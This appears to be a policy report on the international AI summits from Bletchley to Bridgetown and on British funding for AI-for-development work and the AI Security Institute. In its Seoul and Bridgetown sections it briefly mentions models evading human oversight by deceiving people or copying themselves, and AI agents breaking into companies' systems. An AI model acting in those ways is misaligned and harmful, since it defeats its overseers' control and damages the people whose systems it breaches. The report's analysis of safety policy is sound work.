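| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier models | One sentence welcoming policies that could help developing countries | 28 countries and the EU | No money in the declaration; a plan to meet again in 2024 |
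| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with weapons and evasion of human oversight; plans for risk thresholds | Education, joint research and talent development | 27 countries and the EU | No money; thresholds and company safety frameworks due by the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | No specific severe risk; praise for the two earlier summits | Help for developing countries among the aims | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK | $400 million for a public-interest AI body; contributions under a separate charter due by 30 June 2025 |
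| New Delhi, February 2026 | None; one paragraph on security | Affordable access to AI for "all countries", with no mention of aid | 90 countries and two organisations | None |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | A proposed risk framework with independent oversight | A call for more investment | An appeal from the hosts, with no list of signatories | A framework requested within a year; no firm funding |

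Safety passages shrank after Seoul, but capacity-building did not receive correspondingly more attention, because governments' promises to developing countries in these texts stayed weak throughout.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models have the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. This focus matched Britain's purpose in convening the summit, which the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

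The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's possible uses in health, education and food security, and later welcomes "development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries build AI capacity. It includes no money or deadline for such help. On the summit's first day, Britain separately announced an £80 million AI-for-development collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others that would start in Africa.

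Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The session on testing was much smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China or any developing country. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had therefore agreed to the declaration's warning about catastrophe but took no part in the session on testing for that risk.

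Britain produced the other lasting results largely by itself. According to a written statement on the UK Parliament website, it launched its AI Safety Institute and announced a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report became the International AI Safety Report.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leaders from ten countries and the EU named safety, innovation and inclusivity as priorities. The ministers' statement the next day was more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley Declaration, although Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that the broader agenda should have weakened the safety text. Ministers described models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to identify thresholds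 at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and to develop proposals for discussion before the next summit.

Sixteen companies accepted a similar deadline under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Several companies, but not all, met the deadline. The commitments were voluntary, but outsiders could at least check whether a company had published a framework.

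The ministers also went a little further on capacity-building. They wanted to narrow digital divides through education and to work with developing countries on joint research and talent development, but they attached no budget to either aim. Twenty-seven countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, supported the statement, as did the EU. China did not support it, although it had signed the declaration at Bletchley.

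### Paris

The statement that governments signed in Paris in February 2025 omits the thresholds. Its signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's threat to the integrity of information, not biological weapons.

Development gained more definite commitments. The signatories wanted to reduce digital divides and help developing countries build AI capacity. They also supported a platform for public-interest AI, and its backers launched an organisation called Current AI with $400 million from France, foundations and companies. A smaller group of countries signed a charter on AI in the public interest and agreed to identify their contributions by 30 June 2025. That deadline concerned access to data, models and compute, whereas the deadlines set in Seoul nine months earlier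 had concerned severe risk. This change is the best evidence in the summit series that development displaced safety.

However, Current AI funds public-interest AI generally and is not an aid programme for developing countries. Its $400 million was also far smaller than the €109 billion of private investment for France that Emmanuel Macron announced.

### New Delhi

India organised its summit in February 2026 around seven themes, which it called "chakras", a Sanskrit word for wheels that the organisers translated as pillars. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) attaches at least one voluntary product to each:

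- Human capital has guiding principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
- Access for social empowerment has a platform for exchanging knowledge and practices.
- Secure and trusted AI has the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.
- Resilience, innovation and efficiency has principles for efficient AI systems and a playbook on infrastructure.
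- Science has an international network of research institutions.
- Democratising AI resources has the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.
- Economic growth and social good has the Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries copy successful uses of AI.

The Charter, a voluntary and non-binding framework, comes closest to capacity-building. It aims to promote access to basic AI resources, encourage innovation suited to local needs and strengthen AI ecosystems within each country's laws. Governments only "take note" of it, a phrase diplomats use when they do not want to endorse a document. A university could cite the Charter when asking a donor for a chip cluster, but the Charter would not oblige the donor to fund one.

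The safety provisions are just as soft. Signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks, and say that it remains important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". A regulator with few staff could adapt the tools and benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons instead of writing its own. But tests that developers are free to ignore offer weak protection against the harms that worried ministers in Seoul.

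The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier". It also omits "developing countries" and "capacity-building", and uses "voluntary" ten times. Although New Delhi hosted the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country, the Bletchley Declaration had a clearer sentence about helping such countries. The New Delhi declaration therefore left out safety without making a firm promise of aid instead.

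Outside the declaration, companies made voluntary commitments to share information on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, and Bengio presented the new edition of his safety report. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that investors pledged over $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for "deep tech" ventures. The declaration includes neither sum.

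#### How many countries signed

Press counts of who joined the New Delhi Declaration differ mainly because governments kept joining. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had announced a total of 88 as of 21 February, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia is the only other addition on the ministry's list.

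On 31 May 2026, the list had 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) therefore correctly refers to "more than 90 countries and international organisations", but "more than 90 countries" would be incorrect.

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye signed the New Delhi declaration. Barbados, which hosted its own summit nine months later, did not sign either. The New Delhi summit was more inclusive than its predecessors, and 12 African countries signed its declaration, compared with three at Bletchley, but the continent's other 42 countries did not.

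#### The American endorsement

India released the declaration on 21 February. The United States must have signed by then, because it was not among the four countries that joined later. A day earlier, Common Dreams had reported that the American government apparently would not sign. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

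The declaration contained little for the United States to object to. Kratsios opposed "bureaucracies and centralized control", and the signatories created neither. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. It may also show only that signing required nothing of the United States. The declaration suited the American policy of selling AI abroad, which Kratsios had come to promote.

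Kratsios presented that policy as help for poor countries. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He named lack of money and technical skill as further barriers for these countries. He announced AI programmes at several American finance and development agencies, a new World Bank fund, and a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps.

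The agencies would help developing countries import American chips, cloud services and models. This is a kind of capacity-building, and a health ministry might gain a lot from a volunteer who can get its software working. The imports would also bring American companies new customers. In this case a powerful government did use development as an argument against safety talks, but it also had commercial reasons to dislike them.

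### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN organised the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety separately from the series that began at Bletchley. The UN's stated purpose, according to Global Issues, was to close the gap between growing risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, which makes building that capacity part of AI safety.

António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Several parts of it would be familiar to a safety institute, judging by his remarks and by Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*:

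- independent evaluation of the most advanced models;
- common standards, with comparable assessments and shared terminology;
- more transparency, including reports of serious incidents and near misses across borders;
- credible, independent oversight of the framework itself;
- help for countries to test AI systems under local conditions.

The last element would let poorer countries apply the others. According to Head Topics, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, described the framework as a structure on which countries could build their own safety infrastructure, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres did not want one model for every country. He pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and to the global capacity-building fund he had proposed. A regulator could train testers at such a centre, but neither man explained who would pay the testers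 afterwards.

The deadline is less firm than some headlines suggest. In his speech, Guterres asked governments "to develop within the next year" a framework open to all countries, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the closing press conference, he said the call from Bridgetown was for member states to "begin discussions", dpa-AFX reported. Governments could easily begin discussions without developing a framework within the year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

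The organisers had planned two roundtables. The first seems to have dealt with risks and the proposed framework. The second covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, in response to developing countries' fear of missing out on AI's benefits. The plan gave safety and capacity-building about equal room at a meeting with "AI safety" in its title. The organisers left out military uses of AI, although Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

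They also planned no negotiated outcome. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The hosts ended the day by issuing the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which they asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the "Global South", Xinhua reported. Berliner Zeitung described it as a political appeal without firm funding. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing and said it was unclear who would formally support the call.

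Guterres and Mia Mottley, the hosts in Bridgetown, could more easily be ambitious because they needed only to agree with each other. In New Delhi, any sentence about independent oversight would have needed the consent of every government that wanted to sign. The Bridgetown call is therefore better evidence of what the UN secretariat and a small island state want than of what governments will accept.

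Mottley said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

### Why the agenda changed

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a summit has limited room and that new subjects push safety out. Paris fits this fairly well, since the organisers left little space for risk while adding jobs, culture and public-interest AI. But the Seoul ministers had also added two priorities, and they still wrote the most detailed safety text of the five. New Delhi did not lack time or space either. The summit ran for six days and drew about 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley lasted two days and had a closed guest list. Delegates in New Delhi who wanted to discuss loss of control could find a session on it.

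Space in a declaration is more limited because governments have to agree on every line. The New Delhi signatories still wrote general sentences about both frontier AI safety and capacity-building, rather than filling the space with promises to developing countries.

The hosts' interests explain more of how the summits divided their attention. Rishi Sunak's government wanted Britain to lead on frontier safety, and Britain hosted or co-hosted both summits that produced detailed safety texts. France wanted investment. India wanted to spread AI quickly and to speak for countries that had not been central to earlier talks. Barbados must rely heavily on systems built by foreign companies, so it has good reason to ask for both protection and access.

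A host may also care about how many countries sign. While the declaration was still open, Common Dreams reported, Vaishnaw said of the endorsing countries that "we are just trying to maximize the number". Governments disagree about AI rules, so a host that wants 90 signatures has a reason to remove anything that one of them might refuse. This would weaken provisions on both aid and safety, and both were weakened.

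This explanation is hard to test. There were only five summits, each with a different host, so the host's effect can't easily be separated from whatever else changed that year.

Most of the other changes came from Washington. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and within hours cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios later put it. The American government then renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Brookings notes that the centre still convenes the international network of similar bodies.

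Britain's position is harder to interpret. At the Paris summit, it wanted more on national security and refused to sign the statement. Days later, it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Yet a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains hardly any more on security than the Paris statement. British ministers may have decided that a declaration was no longer worth arguing over.

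The order of events suggests that the hosts' interests caused the first change. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, France was already calling its meeting the AI Action Summit, six months before the American election and nine months before Vance's speech. A different election result might have led to a stronger statement in Paris, but the organisers had chosen a wider agenda before the vote.

American policy probably mattered more in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, has the same security paragraph as the final version, so American officials did not weaken that paragraph in the last days before signing. They may have asked for changes earlier, or India may have written a text it expected them to accept. Either way, the United States would probably not have signed a declaration with risk thresholds. It did not sign the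 Paris Call of November 2026, which focused on severe risk and did not cover development.

India could still have chosen a stronger safety text with fewer signatories. France had published its statement in 2025 without American or British support. American policy made it harder to get wide support for a strong safety text, and India decided to keep the wider support.

At Bridgetown, a summit in a developing country with a roundtable on access, the hosts asked for independent evaluation of powerful models. This is evidence against the idea that attention to development pushed safety out. As far as anyone knows, the United States had not changed its view of global governance, but the hosts did not need its signature. They also met after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems and leading developers had themselves warned of the dangers. Those events gave governments with no frontier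 developer a reason to address safety, and may explain its return better than any change in how hosts divide an agenda.

Limited room therefore has the least support of the three explanations. It describes part of what went wrong in Paris, where investment took up more space than aid did. Campaigners who want severe risk back in the declarations would do better to lobby the next host and the US government than to oppose a session on capacity-building.

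### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in the main series on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" is back in the official themes, but the wording does not commit the hosts to discussing loss of control or weapons.

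The motto of Switzerland's 2027 AI summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run the CERN laboratory, in charge of carrying out the plans. It expects the event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, none of which funds safety work or AI capacity.

Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, also said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to emphasise developing countries' participation, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The summit will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN-backed event about practical uses of AI. This should make it easier for officials from small delegations to attend both on one trip. It will also place the summit alongside exhibitors showing their products.

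The Swiss announcements cover themes and logistics, and the hosts have not said whether they will seek a negotiated declaration. The summit is well timed for Guterres's proposal because it falls about seven months into the year he gave governments to develop a framework. If Switzerland put the framework on the agenda, ministers could settle a few practical points, such as what counts as a serious incident and which countries need help reporting one. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

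## The UK AI for Development Programme and the UK's safety budget

Britain offered developing countries money at the Bletchley summit, which summit hosts seldom did. Its share of the £80 million collaboration announced there was £38 million for AI4D, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). In the same week, Britain launched what is now the AI Security Institute. It has funded both AI safety and capacity-building for about three years, so its budgets are a good place to check whether funding one has reduced funding for the other.

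### Who pays for AI4D

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, run the AI for Development (AI4D) programme. The FCDO provides most of the money, and IDRC adds some of its own and manages the grants. They built AI4D on a CAD 20 million programme for Africa that IDRC and Sida, the Swedish aid agency, started in 2020.

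The published totals are hard to compare because they cover different funders and regions.

| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| £80 million, or CAD 130 million (2023) | The wider collaboration: £38 million from Britain, £20.5 million from IDRC and £24.7 million from the Gates Foundation |
| CAD 70 million (2023) | The FCDO and IDRC programme as first planned, mainly for Africa, with CAD 11.2 million from IDRC |
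| £20 million, or CAD 35 million (2024) | Expansion into poorer countries of the Indo-Pacific |
| £63.6 million (2025) | The enlarged programme up to March 2029, with £53 million from FCDO |
| More than CAD 100 million | The enlarged programme in Canadian dollars |

The £80 million is the total, rounded down, of three separate contributions that Mlanjira reported in *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development in world’s poorest countries*. The Gates Foundation had announced its share in Dakar the month before. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) put the centre's contribution to the joint programme at CAD 11.2 million, about a third of the £20.5 million counted as its share of the total. The larger figure probably includes other AI research that IDRC was funding anyway.

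Britain and Canada announced another £20 million for the joint programme in 2024, according to AI4D. The original £38 million, about £7 million of Canadian money and this £20 million come to roughly £65 million, close to the £63.6 million in FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the programme's first annual review. If the total arose this way, Britain supplied about £15 million of the expansion. The Canadian figures also fit, since CAD 70 million and CAD 35 million make CAD 105 million, and IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* gives the total as more than CAD 100 million.

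Britain therefore pays about 83% of the budget. Its £53 million averages £10.6 million a year over five years, but spending started lower. FCDO had disbursed £6.46 million by April 2025, after a first year in which staff mostly designed projects and signed up partners.

### What the money buys

Our hypothetical university lab has real counterparts. By April 2025, FCDO counted twelve AI4D labs at public universities in eleven African countries. Ten received British funding, and IDRC alone funded the other two, in Mali and Burkina Faso. The labs in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened, which may be why officials described another lab as the twelfth six months later.

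These labs are cheap. The University of Rwanda's costs CAD 1 million over 48 months, according to IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs*, and an earlier grant to the University of Dodoma in Tanzania was almost the same size. If all twelve labs cost about that much, they would take roughly an eighth of the programme's budget. A lab with CAD 250,000 a year can support some graduate students and a few staff, but it can't buy a large cluster of chips.

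AI4D funds computing power through a separate project. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* describes a grant of CAD 8,373,900 over 36 months, more than eight times the cost of the Rwandan lab. It will give African researchers, mainly at universities, access to cloud services and to a new cluster, which IDRC expects to be the continent's first reserved for university AI research on development. The project will also study what compute these researchers need, so that governments and donors do not buy the wrong equipment. The grant is less than 1% of the $1 billion that a single frontier training run may cost by 2027.

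The rest of the money pays for several kinds of work:

- Policy research: AI4D funds policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa. IDRC's *Call for concept notes* also offered up to CAD 1 million per project for research on how AI affects African economies and societies.
- Data: grantees record and label speech, crop diseases and medical images. AI4D and the Gates Foundation have also agreed to invest £8 million in a hub for African languages.
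- Innovation: networks for farming, health and gender pass on small grants to local teams. One team in Ghana trained a model to identify mosquito species from the sound of their wingbeats.
- Scaling: a lab at the African Centre for Technology Studies mentors innovators who want to expand their products responsibly. It receives CAD 1,977,900 over 48 months, according to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*.

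Some of this work builds safety capacity. The mentoring lab, for example, gives its mentors an audit tool for responsible AI, and policy researchers help governments draft rules. But FCDO does not divide the budget between safety and other work, and many grants would be hard to classify. A dataset of Ghanaian accents, for instance, could help a company sell voice assistants or help a regulator check whether they misunderstand people from northern Ghana.

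### The Cape Town hub

AI4D's most direct contribution to safety is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched the hub on 28 September 2025 (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). It is the first AI4D lab dedicated to policy and governance (IDRC, *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, 2025).

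Staff at the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security plan to develop tools that flag risks in several African languages, help African governments take part in writing international rules, and train people to detect harm from AI. The teaching plans in the hub's *About the Hub* include a mathematical course on technical AI safety, red-teaming workshops, and a separate curriculum in AI diplomacy for policymakers. The hub offers places for 15 honours students, four master's students, and one doctoral student.

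Supporters of safety capacity have this sort of grant in mind. A student who learns to red-team a model could later work for a South African regulator, a bank or a safety institute. ITWeb reported that the hub's staff also intend to study the effects of advanced AI and test ways to reduce its risks over three years. This agenda overlaps with frontier safety.

The research already under way is further from frontier AI safety. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), a major part of the work concerns harms to women and girls, such as those from AI-generated content. Researchers meet community organisations to classify these harms and record them in registers. A regulator could use a register to see which harms are common and which laws fail to cover them, but not to judge whether a frontier model can escape its developer's control.

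The hub could help more with frontier safety if its testers reported faults to the companies that can fix them. In their launch announcements, the funders described a role for African researchers in global rule-making but no arrangement for sending test results to developers or to the AI Security Institute, although such an arrangement would cost little.

The funders' launch announcements and the hub's own page give no budget. The Global Center on AI Governance calls the funding a multi-year grant. Judging by the Rwandan lab and the mentoring lab, it may be worth CAD 1 million to 2 million, or 1% to 2% of AI4D's funding, but that is a guess. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues, calls for an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a grant of that size would pay for little of it. Several of the people who wrote the paper work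 at the two institutions that run the hub.

### What the first annual review found

FCDO gave AI4D an overall score of A+ in April 2025, meaning that the programme moderately exceeded expectations. Its work on getting research to policymakers earned A++, one grade higher. Of 23 indicators of the programme's immediate outputs, 13 had targets for the year. AI4D met three of these targets and exceeded the other ten.

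| Output in the first year | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 |
| New policies or regulations that drew on AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |
| Working papers and conference proceedings | 10 | 19 |
| New or improved datasets | 3 | 6 |
| Downloads of datasets | 400 | 513 |
| Graduate and postgraduate students supported | 10 | 19 |
| Innovations for global health | 47 | 57 |

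The programme achieved nearly double several of its targets in a year spent setting up, so it probably chose easy ones. FCDO's reviewers drew a similar conclusion about the target for papers and recommended more realistic targets. The score is not an independent judgement, because the programme lead and programme manager led the review and a colleague checked its quality. This is a common way to monitor a grant.

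These results measure activity. Nineteen students received support, but FCDO did not report what skills they gained. The mosquito model classified its recordings correctly 92% of the time, but nobody measured whether fewer people caught malaria. The review contains very little about effects on people's lives. It says AI4D-supported innovations reached 1,100 people during the year, and links that figure to maternal and reproductive health projects from the African programme that preceded Britain's involvement. One of those projects was an HIV chatbot for young Kenyans in English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang. Five hundred people had used it, but that figure does not show whether any of them got tested for HIV.

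Ministers have since made much larger claims. In *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference* (Chapman, 2026), Jenny Chapman, then the development minister, said that millions of women in Kenya "can safely manage the risk of their pregnancies" thanks to a chatbot from Jacaranda Health. The chatbot may well be useful, but FCDO's reviewers had counted it in 2025 as an innovation that had already scaled in the earlier programme. British money did not bring it to most of those women, and the number of users does not measure how many had safer pregnancies because of it.

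To measure whether AI4D improves regulation, FCDO plans to count the countries in Africa and Asia that improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance compiles this index with money from FCDO and IDRC, and other AI4D grantees advise some of the governments it scores. One AI4D grantee therefore scores work that other grantees helped to produce, although it publishes its evidence so outsiders can check the scores. A country can also raise its score by writing rules that nobody enforces.

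FCDO rated the programme's overall risk as moderate. Its reviewers worried that donors might overwhelm the few African institutions able to manage large grants, and that conflict in the Middle East could disrupt some projects. They also discussed a Canadian rule against funding researchers with ties to listed foreign institutions, which could restrict grants in the Indo-Pacific. Canada adopted the rule for national security reasons, so security policy already limits capacity-building slightly here. None of the risks they described involved someone misusing a model or chip cluster that AI4D had paid for.

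In September 2026, *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?* (Vota, 2026) still described the A+ review as the latest FCDO had published. The public therefore has no official scores for the years in which AI4D has spent most of its money.

### What the AI Evidence Alliance will evaluate

AI4D's funders seem to know that they have too little evidence about effects. In October 2025 they announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, a £2.75 million initiative to find out which AI tools work in poorer countries and who benefits. FCDO pays £1 million. IDRC, Google.org and Community Jameel, a science charity, provide the rest, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. J-PAL and IDinsight, which specialise in evaluating aid, will carry out the initiative.

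The alliance will fund experimental evaluations. Suppose a health ministry can afford to offer a pregnancy chatbot in only 50 of its 100 districts. Researchers could choose the 50 by lottery and compare how many women in each group of districts reached a hospital in time. Random selection should make the two groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them would probably come from the chatbot. Counting users in the 50 districts would not measure the chatbot's effect, since many of those women might have gone to hospital anyway.

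Such a trial can also detect harm. If the chatbot reassured women who needed urgent care, hospitals in the districts using it would record more emergencies. For patients, detecting this harm is safety work, and the government says it wants the evidence to help reduce bias, exclusion and "systemic harms". The trial would be poor at finding the rare, severe failures that worry frontier safety researchers, because none may occur in 50 districts in a year.

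Britain's £1 million is about 2% of what it is giving AI4D, and the whole alliance can probably afford only a handful of large trials. Google.org is the charitable arm of a company that sells AI, but that need not distort the results, provided the researchers commit in advance to publishing unfavourable ones.

### Whether money could move to the AI Security Institute

If AI4D competes with frontier safety for British money, it most likely competes with the AI Security Institute. In 2023 the government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the Institute. In 2025 the Institute gave its funding as about £66 million a year, though this may have changed. On that figure, Britain spends roughly six times as much on the Institute each year as it plans to spend on AI4D in an average year. In AI4D's first year the ratio was about ten to one.

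The Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is funded from its budget, while AI4D's UK funding comes from the FCDO's aid budget and counts as official development assistance.

If a minister cancelled AI4D to fund the Institute, FCDO would normally spend the programme's £10.6 million for the year on other aid, such as vaccines, because the government sets its aid budget as a share of national income. To move the money to the Institute, the Treasury would have to reduce the aid total and increase DSIT's budget. The Institute's work would not qualify as aid, because the main purpose of aid must be the welfare of people in developing countries. Testing an unreleased American model may protect people in Malawi, but that is not the test's main purpose.

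Moving money the other way, from the safety budget to development, would be easier under the rules but is still unlikely to help developing countries much. The OECD's definition of aid does not stop a government from spending ordinary science money in Ghana. But if that spending qualified as aid, it would count towards the aid target, and the Treasury could then let FCDO spend less elsewhere. Developing countries would gain little or nothing overall, and the Institute would lose an evaluator.

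The Treasury can move money out of aid if the government decides to. In February 2025, ministers decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. A future government could do the same for AI safety. But it could then draw on any area of public spending, and closing AI4D would be an odd way to fund the Institute when hospitals and schools have budgets thousands of times larger.

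FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes a joint programme of the same name, which FCDO and DSIT announced in May 2026, with three to five small projects on subjects such as weather warnings, crops and drug discovery. None of these subjects is frontier safety, but the programme shows that DSIT, the Institute's parent department, can work on an aid project. A similar arrangement could let the Institute's evaluators use aid money to train testers in Cape Town, because the trainees' countries would be the main beneficiaries.

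Officials' time is harder to trace than money. A civil servant who spends a month preparing a joint announcement about African labs cannot spend that month negotiating access to a model. AI4D probably takes up little of British officials' time, since it spends under 5% of its British budget on staff and travel to run the programme, and IDRC does most of the administration.

### The cuts to other aid

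AI4D competes much more directly with other British aid. Bond's *FCDO Annual Report 2025 paints a bleak picture for the communities* (2025) reports that FCDO's spending on aid programmes will fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. ONE's *FCDO annual report 2024-25* (2025) found that the first year's cut was relatively small, at £575 million, and that the government left the larger cuts for later. Even that first cut was about 54 times AI4D's average yearly budget from Britain.

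AI4D's £10.6 million is about 0.16% of the £6.8 billion that FCDO planned to spend on aid programmes in 2026/27, so closing the programme would barely reduce the damage from aid cuts. But £10.6 million is a lot for one clinic network or one country's nursing schools, and programmes like these are closing. Vota reports that FCDO's bilateral aid to Africa was due to fall by 56% from its 2024/25 level.

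The cuts to technology seem fairly light. FCDO has allocated its Global Tech directorate £24 million, £22 million and £24 million for the three years from 2026/27. Vota could not confirm that AI4D belongs to this line. If it does, the programme would absorb about half of the £70 million total, leaving little for internet access or for the digital services that many AI tools need. Under its digital development strategy, Britain still promises to help at least 20 countries halve their connectivity gaps by 2030, but Vota found no published budget for this.

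In this case, a lab that builds AI tools competes for funding with the internet connections people need to use them. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a pregnant woman in rural Kenya to go to a clinic is useful only if the clinic is open and has a midwife. Cuts to ordinary health aid can therefore reduce the value of AI4D's work even if AI4D's own budget is not cut.

FCDO's new approach to aid, published in July 2026, prioritises humanitarian work, health, and climate and nature, but not digital development. AI4D may have to be presented as a health or climate programme to keep its funding after March 2029. Its supporters in FCDO could point out that most of its first year's innovations concerned health. It would be harder to present the Cape Town hub as health or climate work.

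Outsiders will also struggle to track the spending. Bond complained in *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) that the government withheld country allocations until the last moment, despite requests from a parliamentary committee. Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, has lost 40% of its programme budget since April 2026, according to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). A small AI programme reviewed by its own managers would be a sensible subject for ICAI, but the watchdog now has less money for such work.

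### What the loss of USAID changed

USAID, the American aid agency, was a partner in the Bletchley announcement. An early AI4D leaflet, *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, named it as one of four core funders, alongside FCDO, IDRC and Sida. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. AI4D's current page no longer mentions it as a funder.

The immediate loss to AI4D from USAID's exit is difficult to measure. None of the three contributions that made up the £80 million came from the US, so the exit did not reduce the headline total. FCDO's reviewers credited USAID with helping to fund the compute initiative "prior to its restructure", but did not say how much it had paid or whether anyone had replaced the money. The project remains active, and IDRC still lists USAID as a partner on it. By the spring of 2025, IDRC was talking to Global Affairs Canada, Canada's foreign ministry,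 about extra funding for compute.

USAID also supported the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI and paid for early AI projects that AI4D's mentors now hope to expand. Without USAID, AI4D depends more heavily on FCDO, whose aid budget is shrinking. If Britain withdrew before 2029, IDRC's roughly £10.6 million could keep a few labs open but not the whole network.

The indirect effect is probably bigger. USAID paid for clinics, medicines and food programmes on a far larger scale than any AI programme, and other donors now face requests to replace that funding. An FCDO official with £1 million to spend in 2026 must weigh an AI lab against needs that an American grant used to cover.

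### Whether the two aims compete for researchers

AI4D and the AI Security Institute recruit mostly different people. The Institute hires experienced engineers and scientists, largely in London, to test frontier models. AI4D supports master's and doctoral students in cities such as Kumasi and Kigali, many of whom work on farming or health. Few of the 19 students in its first year could have taken a model-testing job in London, and closing AI4D's labs would not have brought the Institute more applicants.

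The overlap will grow if the Cape Town hub succeeds. A graduate who can red-team a model in several languages would be useful to the Institute, a company in California and a South African regulator, but the regulator will probably pay least. If the graduate took a better-paid job elsewhere, frontier safety might benefit, but South Africa would lose a tester. A scholarship could require graduates to work at home for a few years, but there would have to be jobs for them there.

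For now, money seems to limit the number of new safety researchers in Cape Town more than a lack of candidates does. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports that a research fellowship there had funding for six fellows and room for up to nine more, at about $20,500 each. The organisers wrote it to ask for donations, so they had a reason to emphasise unfilled places. Nine more fellows would cost about $185,000, a small sum compared with the Institute's budget or even AI4D's.

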